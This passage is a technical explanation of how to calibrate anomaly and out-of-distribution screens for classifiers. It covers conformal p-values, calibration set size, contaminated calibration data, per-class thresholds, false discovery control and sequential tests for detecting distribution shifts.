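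$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil\text{-th smallest score},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The book uses this value to build prediction intervals, but it serves equally well as an alarm threshold. For 1,000 clean examples and a target of 1%, it is the 991st smallest score, which is the tenth largest. The screen flags any input that scores higher.

These clean examples form the calibration set, and they must not have been used to fit the screen. In a nearest-neighbour screen, every stored example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. The problem is less obvious in a Mahalanobis screen, but the fitting examples still get distances that are too small because the mean and covariance matrix are estimated from them. For a single Gaussian class with 20 features and 45 fitting examples, the average squared distance of those examples is exactly 20, but new clean examples from the same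 distribution average 40. A threshold that passes 95% of the fitting examples would flag roughly three-quarters of new clean inputs.

With over a million training images, this effect on the covariance matrix is negligible. But the network also learned from those images, so it tends to place them closer to their class means than it places new ones.

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, faced the small-sample problem with a robot that reads industrial gauges. They had 45 calibration videos of successful readings and 37 of known failures. Of the seven scores they tried, the Mahalanobis distance caught every OOD video but was "prone to overfitting to the calibration set". It could also flag successful readings that merely looked different. They blame the covariance matrix, whose inverse is unstable when there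 are many features. Another of their scores measures straight-line distance from the mean of the calibration videos, which suggests that they also fitted the Gaussian for the Mahalanobis distance to those videos. Simplifying the matrix made the score more stable but less able to separate normal from OOD videos. The error in predicting the next video frame, a score that needs no covariance matrix, gave better results.

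The clean data therefore need to be split into one part for fitting the score and another for setting the threshold. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) add in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that the scoring function must stay fixed once fitted. They warn that several detectors in PyOD, a popular software library, do not score new data with a fixed function.

When clean examples are scarce, cross-validation wastes fewer of them. The operator divides the examples into, say, ten parts and fits the score ten times, each time leaving out one part and then scoring it, so every example gets a score from a fit that did not include it. This takes more computing and gives a weaker guarantee on the false-alarm rate. For a screen on a finished classifier that never trained on these examples, the extra computing is small because only the means and the covariance matrix need refitting.

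### The conformal p-value

A conformal p-value expresses a new input's score as its rank among the calibration scores:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The numerator of p is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one. If the calibration scores are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12 and a new input scores 8.5, two calibration scores are at least as high, so p is 3/10, or 0.3. An input that scores 20 gets a p of 1/10, the lowest value possible with nine calibration scores.

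Flagging every input whose p-value is at most α is equivalent to using the threshold above. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 1%, the screen raises an alarm if at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score. The p-value is easier to interpret than a raw score because 0.01 means the same for every network and distance formula.

The rule flags a clean input with probability at most α. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in tables, proves this in two sentences. Written out in full, and supposing for now that no two scores are equal, the proof runs as follows:

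1. Suppose the new input is clean. It then comes from the same distribution as the $n$ calibration examples, and every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. Statisticians call this property exchangeability.
2. The new score is therefore equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. Each rank has probability $1/(n+1)$.
3. If the new score has rank $r$ from the top, exactly $r-1$ calibration scores are higher, so $p = r/(n+1)$.
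4. The screen raises an alarm when $r \le \alpha(n+1)$. At most $\alpha(n+1)$ ranks meet this condition, and each has probability $1/(n+1)$, so the probability of an alarm is at most $\alpha$.

Ties do not increase the false-alarm rate. The formula counts every tied calibration score as "at least as high", which can only raise p and make an alarm less likely.

The proof also shows why the p-value formula adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. Otherwise, an input that scored above every calibration example would get a p-value of zero and set off the alarm at any α. With 20 calibration examples, that happens to one clean input in 21, or 4.8%, even if the operator set α to 1%.

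The proof holds even if the score is bad at detecting faults. A screen that scored inputs with random numbers would still keep its false alarms at 1%, but it would catch only 1% of the faults. The proof requires exchangeability, which fails if the calibration pictures are taken in daytime and the camera then runs at night.

Checking the p-values of clean inputs can expose mistakes in the set-up. These p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth below 0.1. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) runs this check on a further set of held-out data. If too many p-values are small, the calibration set does not represent the inputs, or it was also used to fit the score.

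### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, but the operator has only one. If that set happens to contain few high scores, the threshold will be too low, and the screen will raise too many false alarms for as long as it uses that threshold. If a manufacturer installs the same threshold in ten thousand cars, all of them will have this problem.

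Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how far the real rate can stray. For each calibration example, consider the share of all clean inputs that would score higher. If scores are continuous, so that ties do not occur, these shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting the threshold at the tenth-largest score means that the real false-alarm rate is the tenth-smallest of these 1,000 random numbers. Its distribution is known:

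$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1)\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For $n$ = 1,000 and α = 1% this is Beta(10, 991). It has a mean of 1.0%, and 95% of calibration sets give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. In 46% of cases the real rate is above the 1% that the operator asked for.

The formula gives these ranges for other sizes:

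| Calibration examples | Target 1%: middle 95% of real rates | Target 5%: middle 95% of real rates |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.03% to 3.7% | 1.7% to 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 4.6% to 5.4% |

The relative error in the false-alarm rate depends mainly on how many calibration scores fall above the threshold. A 1% target therefore needs about five times as many calibration examples as a 5% target for the same relative precision.

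### How many examples are enough

With n calibration examples, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n+1). A 5% alarm therefore needs at least 19 examples, a 1% alarm at least 99, and a 0.1% alarm at least 999. With fewer, the alarm can never fire, however bad the input. It also never raises a false alarm, so an operator who monitors only false alarms will not notice the failure.

Even 99 examples guarantee the false-alarm rate only on average. Thai and Nguyen (2026) calculate in *How Many Categories Are Enough?* that an operator needs more to be 95% sure that the rate is below a given limit. In the best case, a proposed threshold produces no alarms on $n$ fresh clean examples. If the real false-alarm rate were α, this would happen with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, and the operator can rule out that rate only if the probability is below 5%. This requires at least 14 examples for a limit of 20%,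 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%. The same formula gives 299 for a limit of 1%.

The calibration examples must be independent. Consecutive frames of one video are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from a single drive provide little information about the next drive. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only the highest score from each video for calibration. This is sound, but it left them with 45 scores for successful readings, so the lowest possible p-value was 2.2%.

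Thai and Nguyen study cameras that look for defects in manufactured goods and ask whether pictures of known products can set an alarm threshold for a new one. A guarantee about new products requires counting each known product once, however many pictures of it there are. After they set some products aside for other steps, only three or four remained for the final check, and all 960 versions of their procedure fell back on a p-value threshold of zero, at which the alarm never fires. When they counted pictures instead, they had 72 to 191 units and got a usable threshold in 37% to 60% of cases, but the resulting guarantee covers only the mixture of products already in the collection.

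Another experiment calibrated the screen on the new product alone, using four pictures of sound specimens. The lowest possible p-value is then 0.2, so an alarm set for a false-alarm rate below 20% can never fire. When the test pictures had added noise, the screen flagged 34.1% of sound products on one collection of 15 product categories. On another collection of 12 categories, the rate stayed below 20%. The four reference pictures had no added noise, so the noisy test pictures were not exchangeable with them and the false-alarm guarantee did not apply.

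### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

An operator can guard against an unlucky calibration set by making the alarm harder to set off, and the Beta distribution can be used to work out how much harder. With 1,000 calibration examples, suppose the screen raises an alarm only if at most five calibration scores, instead of nine, are at least as high as the new one. The real false-alarm rate then follows Beta(6, 995), which is above 1% for only 7% of calibration sets.

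This calculation holds for one target rate, fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee that covers all target rates at once. They replace the ordinary p-value $i/(n+1)$ with a larger number $b_i$. They choose these numbers so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the calibration set in hand has the following property: for every $i$, a threshold at the $i$-th largest calibration score has a real false-alarm rate of at most $b_i$. One suitable choice comes from a generalised form of the Simes inequality, a result about sorted random numbers:

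$$b_i = 1-\left(\delta\prod_{j=0}^{i-2}\frac{n/2-j}{n-j}\right)^{2/n}.$$

For $n$ = 1,000 and δ = 10%, $b_4$ is 0.87% and $b_5$ is 1.01%. An alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate can therefore fire only if at most three calibration scores are as high as the new input's score.

| Rule for a 1% alarm, 1,000 examples | Fires if at most this many calibration scores are as high | Average real rate | Calibration sets with a real rate above 1% |
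|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal p-value | 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| 90% confidence, one target fixed in advance | 5 | 0.6% | 7% |
| 90% confidence, all targets at once | 3 | 0.4% | 1% |

The stricter rules miss more faults. The middle row is enough for a screen with a single fixed threshold. The last row is for operators who want to see the scores before choosing the threshold. Bates and colleagues show that the numbers $b_i$ also give an upper limit on the false-alarm rate at every raw score. The operator can plot this limit as a curve and pick any point on it without losing the guarantee.

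Even with unlimited calibration data, the Simes version of a nominal 5% alarm has an average false-alarm rate of at most about 3.75%. Bates and colleagues therefore propose another version that finds the limits by simulation. It is about as strict as the Simes version for very small p-values and less strict for larger ones, and its average rate approaches the target as the calibration set grows. The simulation takes a few seconds for 10,000 examples.

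### Faults hidden in the calibration data

The discussion so far assumes a clean calibration set, but one taken from a long recording may include a few blurred or blocked frames because nobody inspects every frame. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, find that such contamination usually makes the screen flag too few bad inputs.

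Suppose the target false-alarm rate is 1%, and 5 of 1,000 calibration frames are faulty and have the five highest scores. The threshold is still the tenth-largest score, but this is now only the fifth-largest among the clean frames, so the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.5%. With ten or more such faulty frames, the threshold is the score of a faulty frame, and the screen flags only inputs that score at least as high as that frame.

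Bashari and colleagues prove a general limit. With $n_0$ clean and $n_1$ faulty calibration examples,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F),$$

where $F$ is the average share of the hidden faults that score no higher than the threshold. If the score is any good, most faults score high, $F$ is small and the rate falls below α. The rate can exceed α only if $F$ is greater than $1-\alpha$, which means that the hidden faults look even more normal than clean inputs do. Black frames can have this effect on a Mahalanobis score without normalised features. The damage is small, however. If 50 of 1,000 calibration frames were black and had the lowest scores, the average false-alarm rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.05%. The screen's failure to notice black frames is a far more serious problem.

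They measured the more common, lenient case on CIFAR-10 photographs, with outliers from six other image collections mixed into both the fitting and calibration data. The target false-alarm rate was 1%. The last column compares the number of outliers detected with the number the same score detects after all the hidden outliers are removed from the calibration set.

| Treatment of the calibration set | False-alarm rate with 1%, 3% and 5% hidden outliers | Detections with 5% hidden outliers |
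|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | about half |
| Highest scores deleted without looking | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | about double |
| 50 random examples checked, only the clean ones kept | 0%, 0%, 0% | none |
| 50 highest scores checked, outliers removed | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | about nine-tenths |

Deleting the highest scores is a mistake because some of them belong to clean but unusual inputs, and removing those lowers the threshold too far. The extra detections in the second row come from running at more than three times the intended false-alarm rate. The third row reflects the minimum of 99 examples, since an alarm set to a 1% false-alarm rate cannot fire with 50 or fewer.

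In practice, a person should follow the last row and, before fixing a threshold, check the few dozen calibration inputs with the highest scores, removing only the faulty ones and keeping the clean ones however odd they look. Bashari and colleagues prove that this is approximately safe if the person checks at most $\alpha(n+1)$ inputs, which is only 10 for 1,000 examples and a 1% target. In their tests on space shuttle sensor data with a 2% target, checking more inputs than the proof allows did not push false alarms above the target.

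### One threshold or one per class

Even when the overall false-alarm rate is 5%, the rates for individual classes can differ widely. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) set a single threshold for each of several classifiers and counted false alarms separately for each predicted class. With a nearest-neighbour score, the rates ranged from 1.2% to 11.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 67.5% on a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes.

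Guarrera and colleagues also simulated random changes in the mix of CIFAR-10 classes, which typically moved the overall false-alarm rate by about one percentage point. The traffic-sign figures suggest that the rate could rise much more for a car on a road where the badly affected sign is common.

Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each predicted class. The proof of the conformal guarantee still applies because clean inputs that the classifier labels "stop sign" are exchangeable with one another, so ranking a new one among them keeps the average false-alarm rate for that label at or below α. Raghuram and colleagues use the class earlier. They convert each statistic from a network's layers into a p-value by comparing it with those of clean inputs in the same class, then merge the p-values into one score.

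With a separate threshold for each CIFAR-10 class, Guarrera and colleagues report false-alarm rates between 5.0% and 5.1% for every class. They probably measured these rates on the same images they used to set the thresholds. On fresh data, chance alone would spread the rates from about 3.7% to 6.4%, even with 1,000 calibration examples per class.

The effect on misses varies. These are average miss rates with one threshold and with one per class:

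| Classifier and score | One threshold | One per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbour | 35% | 38% |
| House numbers, nearest neighbour | 6% | 6% |
| Traffic signs, nearest neighbour | 49% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, nearest neighbour | 77% | 71% |
| ImageNet, highest raw output | 57% | 65% |

Guarrera and colleagues consider the drawback slight and well worth accepting, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but too favorable for traffic signs and ImageNet. On traffic signs, though, the single threshold had a lower miss rate partly because it rejected most pictures of some signs, whether or not they were clean.

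Rare classes are the main obstacle to setting a separate threshold for each class. Each class needs its own calibration set, so a 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 99 clean examples per class, or 99,000 for ImageNet. ImageNet's standard validation set has only 50 per class. With 50 examples, an alarm set to 5% can fire, but its actual false-alarm rate for a class could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10.6%, about as uneven as the CIFAR-10 rates that separate thresholds were meant to correct. A sensible compromise is to give common classes their own thresholds and let similar rare classes share one. The guarantee then holds for each group as a whole, as long as the operator chooses the groups before seeing the calibration scores.

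## False alarms when faults are rare and conditions change

A screen that flags only 1% of clean inputs can still raise mostly false alarms, because clean inputs may outnumber corrupted ones by a thousand to one. Suppose such a screen checks 10,000 inputs, 10 of which are corrupted, and detects 9 of those 10. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 clean inputs, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

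### How many alarms are real

The share of real alarms depends on the base rate π (the share of inputs that really are corrupted or OOD), the detection rate $d$ and the false-alarm rate $f$:

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

With the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, other base rates give very different results:

| Base rate | Real alarms per 10,000 inputs | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Share real |
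|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

A test set with equal numbers of clean and corrupted inputs has a base rate of 50%, so it can hide the problem completely.

To make half the alarms real at a base rate of 0.1%, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.09% without losing any detections. A conformal threshold that strict needs about 1,100 calibration examples before it can raise any alarm, and it will usually miss more faults. But the looser threshold produces more false alarms, and Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms waste investigators' time and lead people to stop trusting the system.

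### Choosing the threshold by cost

If the operator can put a cost on each error, the best threshold follows from the costs and the base rate. Let $c_F$ be the cost of a false alarm, $c_M$ the cost of a miss, and $m$ the miss rate. The average cost per input is

$$(1-\pi)\,f\,c_F+\pi\,m\,c_M.$$

Raising the threshold slightly saves some false alarms and adds some misses. The cost is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is at the score $s$ for which

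$$\frac{g_{\text{bad}}(s)}{g_{\text{clean}}(s)}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_F}{c_M}.$$

Here $g_{\text{bad}}(s)$ and $g_{\text{clean}}(s)$ describe how common the score $s$ is among bad and clean inputs. The rule assumes the ratio on the left rises with the score. If 0.1% of inputs are bad and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right-hand side is about 10. The screen should then flag an input only if its score is at least ten times as common among bad inputs as among clean ones.

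The three invented threshold settings from the beginning had false-alarm rates of 30%, 5% and 1% and miss rates of 5%, 20% and 50%. Applied to 10,000 inputs with 10 bad ones, they give these daily costs, in units of one false alarm:

| Cost of a miss | No screen | High threshold | Middle | Low | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 150 | 520 | 3,002 | no screen |
| 100 | 1,000 | 600 | 700 | 3,047 | high |
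| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,500 | 3,497 | middle |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 50,100 | 20,500 | 7,997 | low |

If a miss is less than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator is better off without this screen. The middle threshold is the best choice when a miss is between about 133 and 1,665 times as bad, so a rough estimate of this ratio is often good enough. If the base rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, each of these three numbers would be about ten times lower.

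The calculation treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which probably isn't true when there are many. If an operator stops reading alarms after the fiftieth of the day, additional false alarms also cause the operator to miss correct ones.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

When a system collects inputs in batches, such as a day's scans, it can control the share of false alarms more directly. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which two statisticians published in 1995, keeps it below a chosen target $q$ by adapting the threshold to the batch. For $m$ inputs:

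1. Compute a conformal p-value for each input. A low value means that few calibration scores are as high as the input's own.
2. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
3. Compare the $k$-th lowest p-value with the limit $kq/m$.
4. Find the largest $k$ whose p-value is within its limit, and flag the $k$ inputs with the lowest p-values. If no p-value is within its limit, flag nothing.

Suppose a batch has ten inputs, the calibration set has 999 examples and the target is 10%. The limits are then 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10.

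| k | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.440 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.680 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.930 | 0.10 | no | no |

The procedure flags four inputs. The p-value of 0.034 is above its limit, but the procedure still flags that input because the next p-value, 0.036, is within its limit. A fixed threshold of 0.10 would have flagged six inputs.

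The limits come from estimating the share of alarms that are false. If all ten inputs were clean, about 10 × 0.036 = 0.36 of them would have a p-value of 0.036 or less. Four inputs do, so the estimated share is 0.36/4, or 9%. With a threshold of 0.090, the estimate is 0.9/6, or 15%, which is over the target.

The estimate is too cautious when many inputs are bad, because it counts every input as clean. Storey's correction estimates the number of clean inputs from the high p-values, which come mostly from clean inputs. Two of the ten p-values are above 0.5. The correction adds one for safety and doubles the result, because only about half of clean p-values fall above 0.5. This gives an estimate of six clean inputs, so the target can rise from 10% to 10%/0.6, or 16.7%, and the procedure then flags six inputs. When faults are rare, nearly all inputs are clean, so the correction helps very little.

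Rare faults also require a very large calibration set. With 1,000 calibration examples, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.001. For 10,000 inputs and a 10% target, the limit reaches this value only at $k$ = 100, so the procedure would flag either nothing or at least 100 inputs. With 10 faults a day, it would almost never raise an alarm. The calibration set would need about 11,000 examples for nine detected faults to be enough to raise an alarm by themselves.

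Hennhöfer and colleagues ran the procedure on space shuttle sensor data with 1,000 calibration examples, aiming for at most 20% of alarms to be false. The screen found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false. The procedure needs the whole batch before it can decide which inputs to flag. Versions for inputs that arrive one at a time flag fewer of them because they cannot use later p-values.

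### Why a shared calibration set does not break the guarantee

All the p-values in a batch come from comparisons with the same calibration set, so if that set happens to contain few high scores, they are all too low. Bates and colleagues calculate that the correlation between the p-values of any two clean inputs is $1/(n+2)$ for $n$ calibration examples, or about 0.001 when $n$ is 1,000.

Even such a weak correlation can make some tests unreliable. Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of a batch's p-values to decide whether the batch contains any outliers, and it assumes that the p-values are independent. If a clean batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a real rate of about 20%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or more. An operator who has one of these calibration sets and pools each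 day's p-values to check for outliers could get false alarms on most days.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid because the p-values are positively dependent, meaning that they tend to be low together or high together. When a clean input gets an unusually low p-value, other inputs probably do too, so the batch has more alarms and each false one is a smaller share of them. Statisticians had already proved that the procedure works under this kind of dependence, and Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values have it. They also showed that Storey's correction stays valid for conformal p-values, although it can fail for other positively dependent p-values.

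However, this guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. The stricter p-values for a single calibration set make it hold for the operator's own set with a chosen probability, but they lead to fewer detections. Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of independent inputs are also independent.

### Bounds for every threshold at once

The guarantee holds only if the operator chooses the target in advance. An operator who sees too few alarms at a 5% target and then tries 10% and 15% breaks it. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) show this in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, using a search for promising drugs. They raised the target in steps of five percentage points until the procedure selected at least 5% of the candidates. The actual share of false selections exceeded the final target.

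Their solution is an upper bound on the share of false alarms that holds at every threshold at once, with a chosen probability such as 90%. They use the fact that the ranks of clean inputs among clean calibration examples follow the same distribution whatever the data or the score. A computer can therefore simulate them with random numbers:

1. Draw random numbers to stand for the calibration scores and the scores of a clean batch, and compute the batch's p-values.
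2. Record the share of p-values at or below each threshold $t$, which gives a rising curve.
3. Repeat this many times and find a limit $G(t)$ that 90% of the curves stay below at every threshold.
4. In the real batch of $m$ inputs, count the alarms $R(t)$ at each threshold. The share of false alarms is then at most $mG(t)/R(t)$.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs has 40 alarms at a threshold where $G(t)$ is 1.8%. At most 18 of the alarms, or 45%, are false. Results at other thresholds can tighten this bound. If a stricter threshold gives 30 alarms, of which at most 5 are false, at least 25 are real. These 25 are also among the 40, so at most 15 of the 40 can be false, which lowers the bound to 37.5%. Song and colleagues tighten the bound further by estimating an upper limit on the number of clean inputs in the batch.

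In simulations with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 new inputs, a tenth of them outliers, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs. The target was 90, so the bound is somewhat looser than necessary. At any single threshold, it can also be looser than a bound made for that threshold alone, but it lets the operator choose a threshold after seeing the results, as people tend to do.

### When the mix of classes changes

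All these guarantees assume that clean inputs keep coming from the same distribution as the calibration set. The false-alarm rate can drift without any fault in the camera or the classifier, simply because some classes become more common. If class $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the clean inputs and has a false-alarm rate $f_c$, the overall rate is

$$f=\sum_c w_c f_c.$$

One sign in the traffic-sign tests had a false-alarm rate of 67.5%. Suppose this sign makes up 1% of the calibration images and the overall false-alarm rate is 5%. In an area where 10% of the signs are of this kind, the overall rate rises to 10.7%.

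In many thousands of CIFAR-10 simulations, Guarrera and colleagues drew two random mixes of the ten classes, set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on the first mix, and measured the rate at that threshold on the second. The more the two mixes differed, the more widely the false-alarm rate varied. The typical change was about one percentage point. An increase of that size adds about 100 false alarms a day on 9,990 clean inputs, as many as the screen in the opening example raises in total.

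In another 1,000 runs, Guarrera and colleagues multiplied the number of test images in each class by a random factor between 1 and 10. With a single threshold, the false-alarm rate for each class varied from run to run. Using a separate threshold for each predicted class largely prevented this. They add that an attacker could exploit a single threshold by sending many clean inputs from a class with a high false-alarm rate until the operator makes the screen less sensitive.

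### When recording conditions change

Separate thresholds do not help if the images within each class change. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) give the example of a hospital that replaces an imaging scanner. The new scanner works and the patients are the same, but its images may all lie slightly further from the training data.

A small shift in the scores of clean inputs can greatly increase false alarms because the threshold is in the tail of the distribution. If clean scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them, raising all scores by half a standard deviation increases the rate to 3.4%, and raising them by a full standard deviation increases it to 9.2%. With 10,000 clean inputs a day, false alarms would rise from 100 to about 340 or 920. If the scores fall instead, the screen raises fewer alarms but may miss more faults.

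The new scanner's images are technically OOD, so the screen correctly detects a difference. But the hospital needs one message that the images have changed rather than hundreds of separate alarms about individual patients.

### Telling a lasting shift from isolated alarms

Sequential tests accumulate evidence over many inputs and raise an alarm only when the scores change persistently. Several recent tests, including the method of Liu and colleagues, are based on an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

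The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Each new input has a rank $r$, the share of scores in a fixed reference set that are no higher than its own. If nothing has changed, ranks average about 0.5. Before each input the gambler chooses a stake $\eta$ between −1 and 1, positive to bet on high ranks and negative to bet on low ones. The input then multiplies the wealth by

$$1+\kappa\left(\eta\,(r-\tfrac12)-|\eta|\,\epsilon\right),\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{1/2+\epsilon}.$$

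The term with ε reduces the return on every bet. This allows for a slightly unrepresentative reference set, which would make the ranks tend too high or too low even without a shift. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, ε is 0.043.

The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100. Without a shift, no bet is profitable on average, so a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever reaching that level to 1%. There is also a 5% chance that the reference set is unrepresentative, which brings the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most about 6%. Older methods typically guarantee only a long average time until the first false alarm, which will still come eventually.

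A single odd input cannot set off this alarm, because no input can more than double the wealth. Starting from 1, the gambler needs at least seven winning bets to reach 100. Under a lasting shift, the wealth grows quickly. If every rank moved to 0.8, a constant stake of 0.5 would multiply the wealth by 1.24 per input and reach 100 after 22 inputs.

The reference set has to stay fixed. Standard conformal versions of the test compare each score with all earlier ones, including those from after the shift, which makes later inputs look normal. Even with a fixed set, a shift may come after months of normal operation, when losing bets have used up the gambler's wealth. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an earlier method's median detection delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal inputs.

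To fix this, they divide the starting wealth among many gamblers who begin at different times, so the one who begins just after the shift has lost nothing. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the length of the normal period, and they prove that no method with the same kind of guarantee can do fundamentally better. In tests on synthetic data and artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, the method detected shifts that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs two to five times faster than earlier methods.

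The two-sided bets can also help detect a covered camera lens. Some Mahalanobis screens give black frames very low anomaly scores, so a covered lens never triggers the alarm. But a long series of very low scores is itself a change, and bets on low ranks would accumulate evidence of it.

The test is much less useful for intermittent faults. If 5% of inputs became faulty and ranked above every reference score, the average rank would rise only from 0.5 to 0.525. With 1,000 reference scores, that rise is smaller than the test's margin for error in the reference sample, so the alarm would probably never sound. An operator still needs the ordinary screen for individual inputs.

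*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the correction by calculating the odds from earlier ranks. If nothing has changed, those ranks determine the exact probabilities for the next one, so bets at these odds are fair. For example, if many inputs have landed between two particular reference scores, the next is more likely to land there too. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it holds on average over reference sets, while that of Liu and colleagues holds for any particular set that is representative enough.

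These tests can fail on video because they assume that successive scores are independent or at least exchangeable. A cloud that passes in one minute can produce hundreds of similar scores in a row, which look like a lasting shift. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises the same objection for forecasting models that adapt during use, because their errors can make successive scores dependent and adaptation can strengthen this dependence. Keeping only one frame from each scene reduces the problem but delays detection.

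An alarm also does not identify its cause. A new scanner, a dirty lens and a change in the mix of patients can all move the ranks. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) criticises conformal monitoring for not showing which patients a shift affects, or whether the shift is in the inputs or only in their relation to the correct answer. The paper favours tests that compare the old and new inputs directly and show which features differ. With either method, someone has to look at the inputs before deciding whether to clean the lens or recalibrate the threshold.

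### Moving the threshold with human labels

People's judgements of individual inputs can also be used to set the threshold. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) use them to keep the miss rate, which they call the false positive rate, below a limit such as 5%. Setting the threshold on clean data alone does not control misses. They cite miss rates of 60% to 96% on the OpenOOD benchmark at the usual 5% false-alarm rate.

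Their method begins by sending every input to an expert, who decides whether it is OOD. Once the method has enough labels, it repeats these steps for each new input:

1. If the score is above the current threshold, send the input to the expert.
2. If it is below, let the classifier answer, but send a random 20% of these inputs to the expert as well.
3. Estimate the miss rate for every possible threshold from the OOD inputs found so far. Each one from the random sample counts five times, because it stands for about four others that nobody checked.
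4. Add a safety margin that shrinks as the number of labelled OOD inputs grows.
5. Choose the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%.

The threshold starts low and rises as the margin shrinks, so the expert gradually sees fewer inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the miss rate stays below the limit throughout, as long as the kinds of OOD input do not change. The guarantee still holds if the clean inputs or the base rate change, but these changes affect the expert's workload.

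In the experiments, the method kept the miss rate below 5%, while a fixed threshold let it rise well above that. Leaving out the safety margin also led to miss rates above 5%. But the experiments used a smaller margin than the proof does, with constants tuned by simulation, so they show that the method works in practice but don't confirm the formal guarantee.

The main obstacle for rare faults is the start-up period. On synthetic scores, Vishwakarma and colleagues measured how many inputs the expert had to label before the method could set a first threshold:

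| Share of inputs that are OOD | Inputs before the first threshold | OOD inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | about 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | about 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | about 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | about 354 |

The method needs about 354 OOD examples each time. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding that many would take about 354,000 inputs. In the opening example, an expert would have to label all 10,000 daily inputs for about 35 days.

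The expert has to keep reviewing clean inputs indefinitely, because the method limits the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate. The synthetic scores follow two overlapping bell curves, and a 5% miss rate on them means flagging about 11% of clean inputs. The expert also checks a random 20% of the unflagged inputs, and so would see about 29% of all clean inputs. This may be acceptable for brain scans, which Vishwakarma and colleagues use as their example, but hardly for video.

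If new kinds of OOD input appear, old labels can make the estimated miss rate too low. The method can therefore use only the most recent labelled OOD examples, such as the last 5,000 or 10,000. A smaller window detects a change sooner, but its safety margin stays wider, so the expert has to label more inputs. When the estimate minus the margin exceeds 5%, the method flags a change in the OOD inputs. It can then restart by sending every input to the expert.

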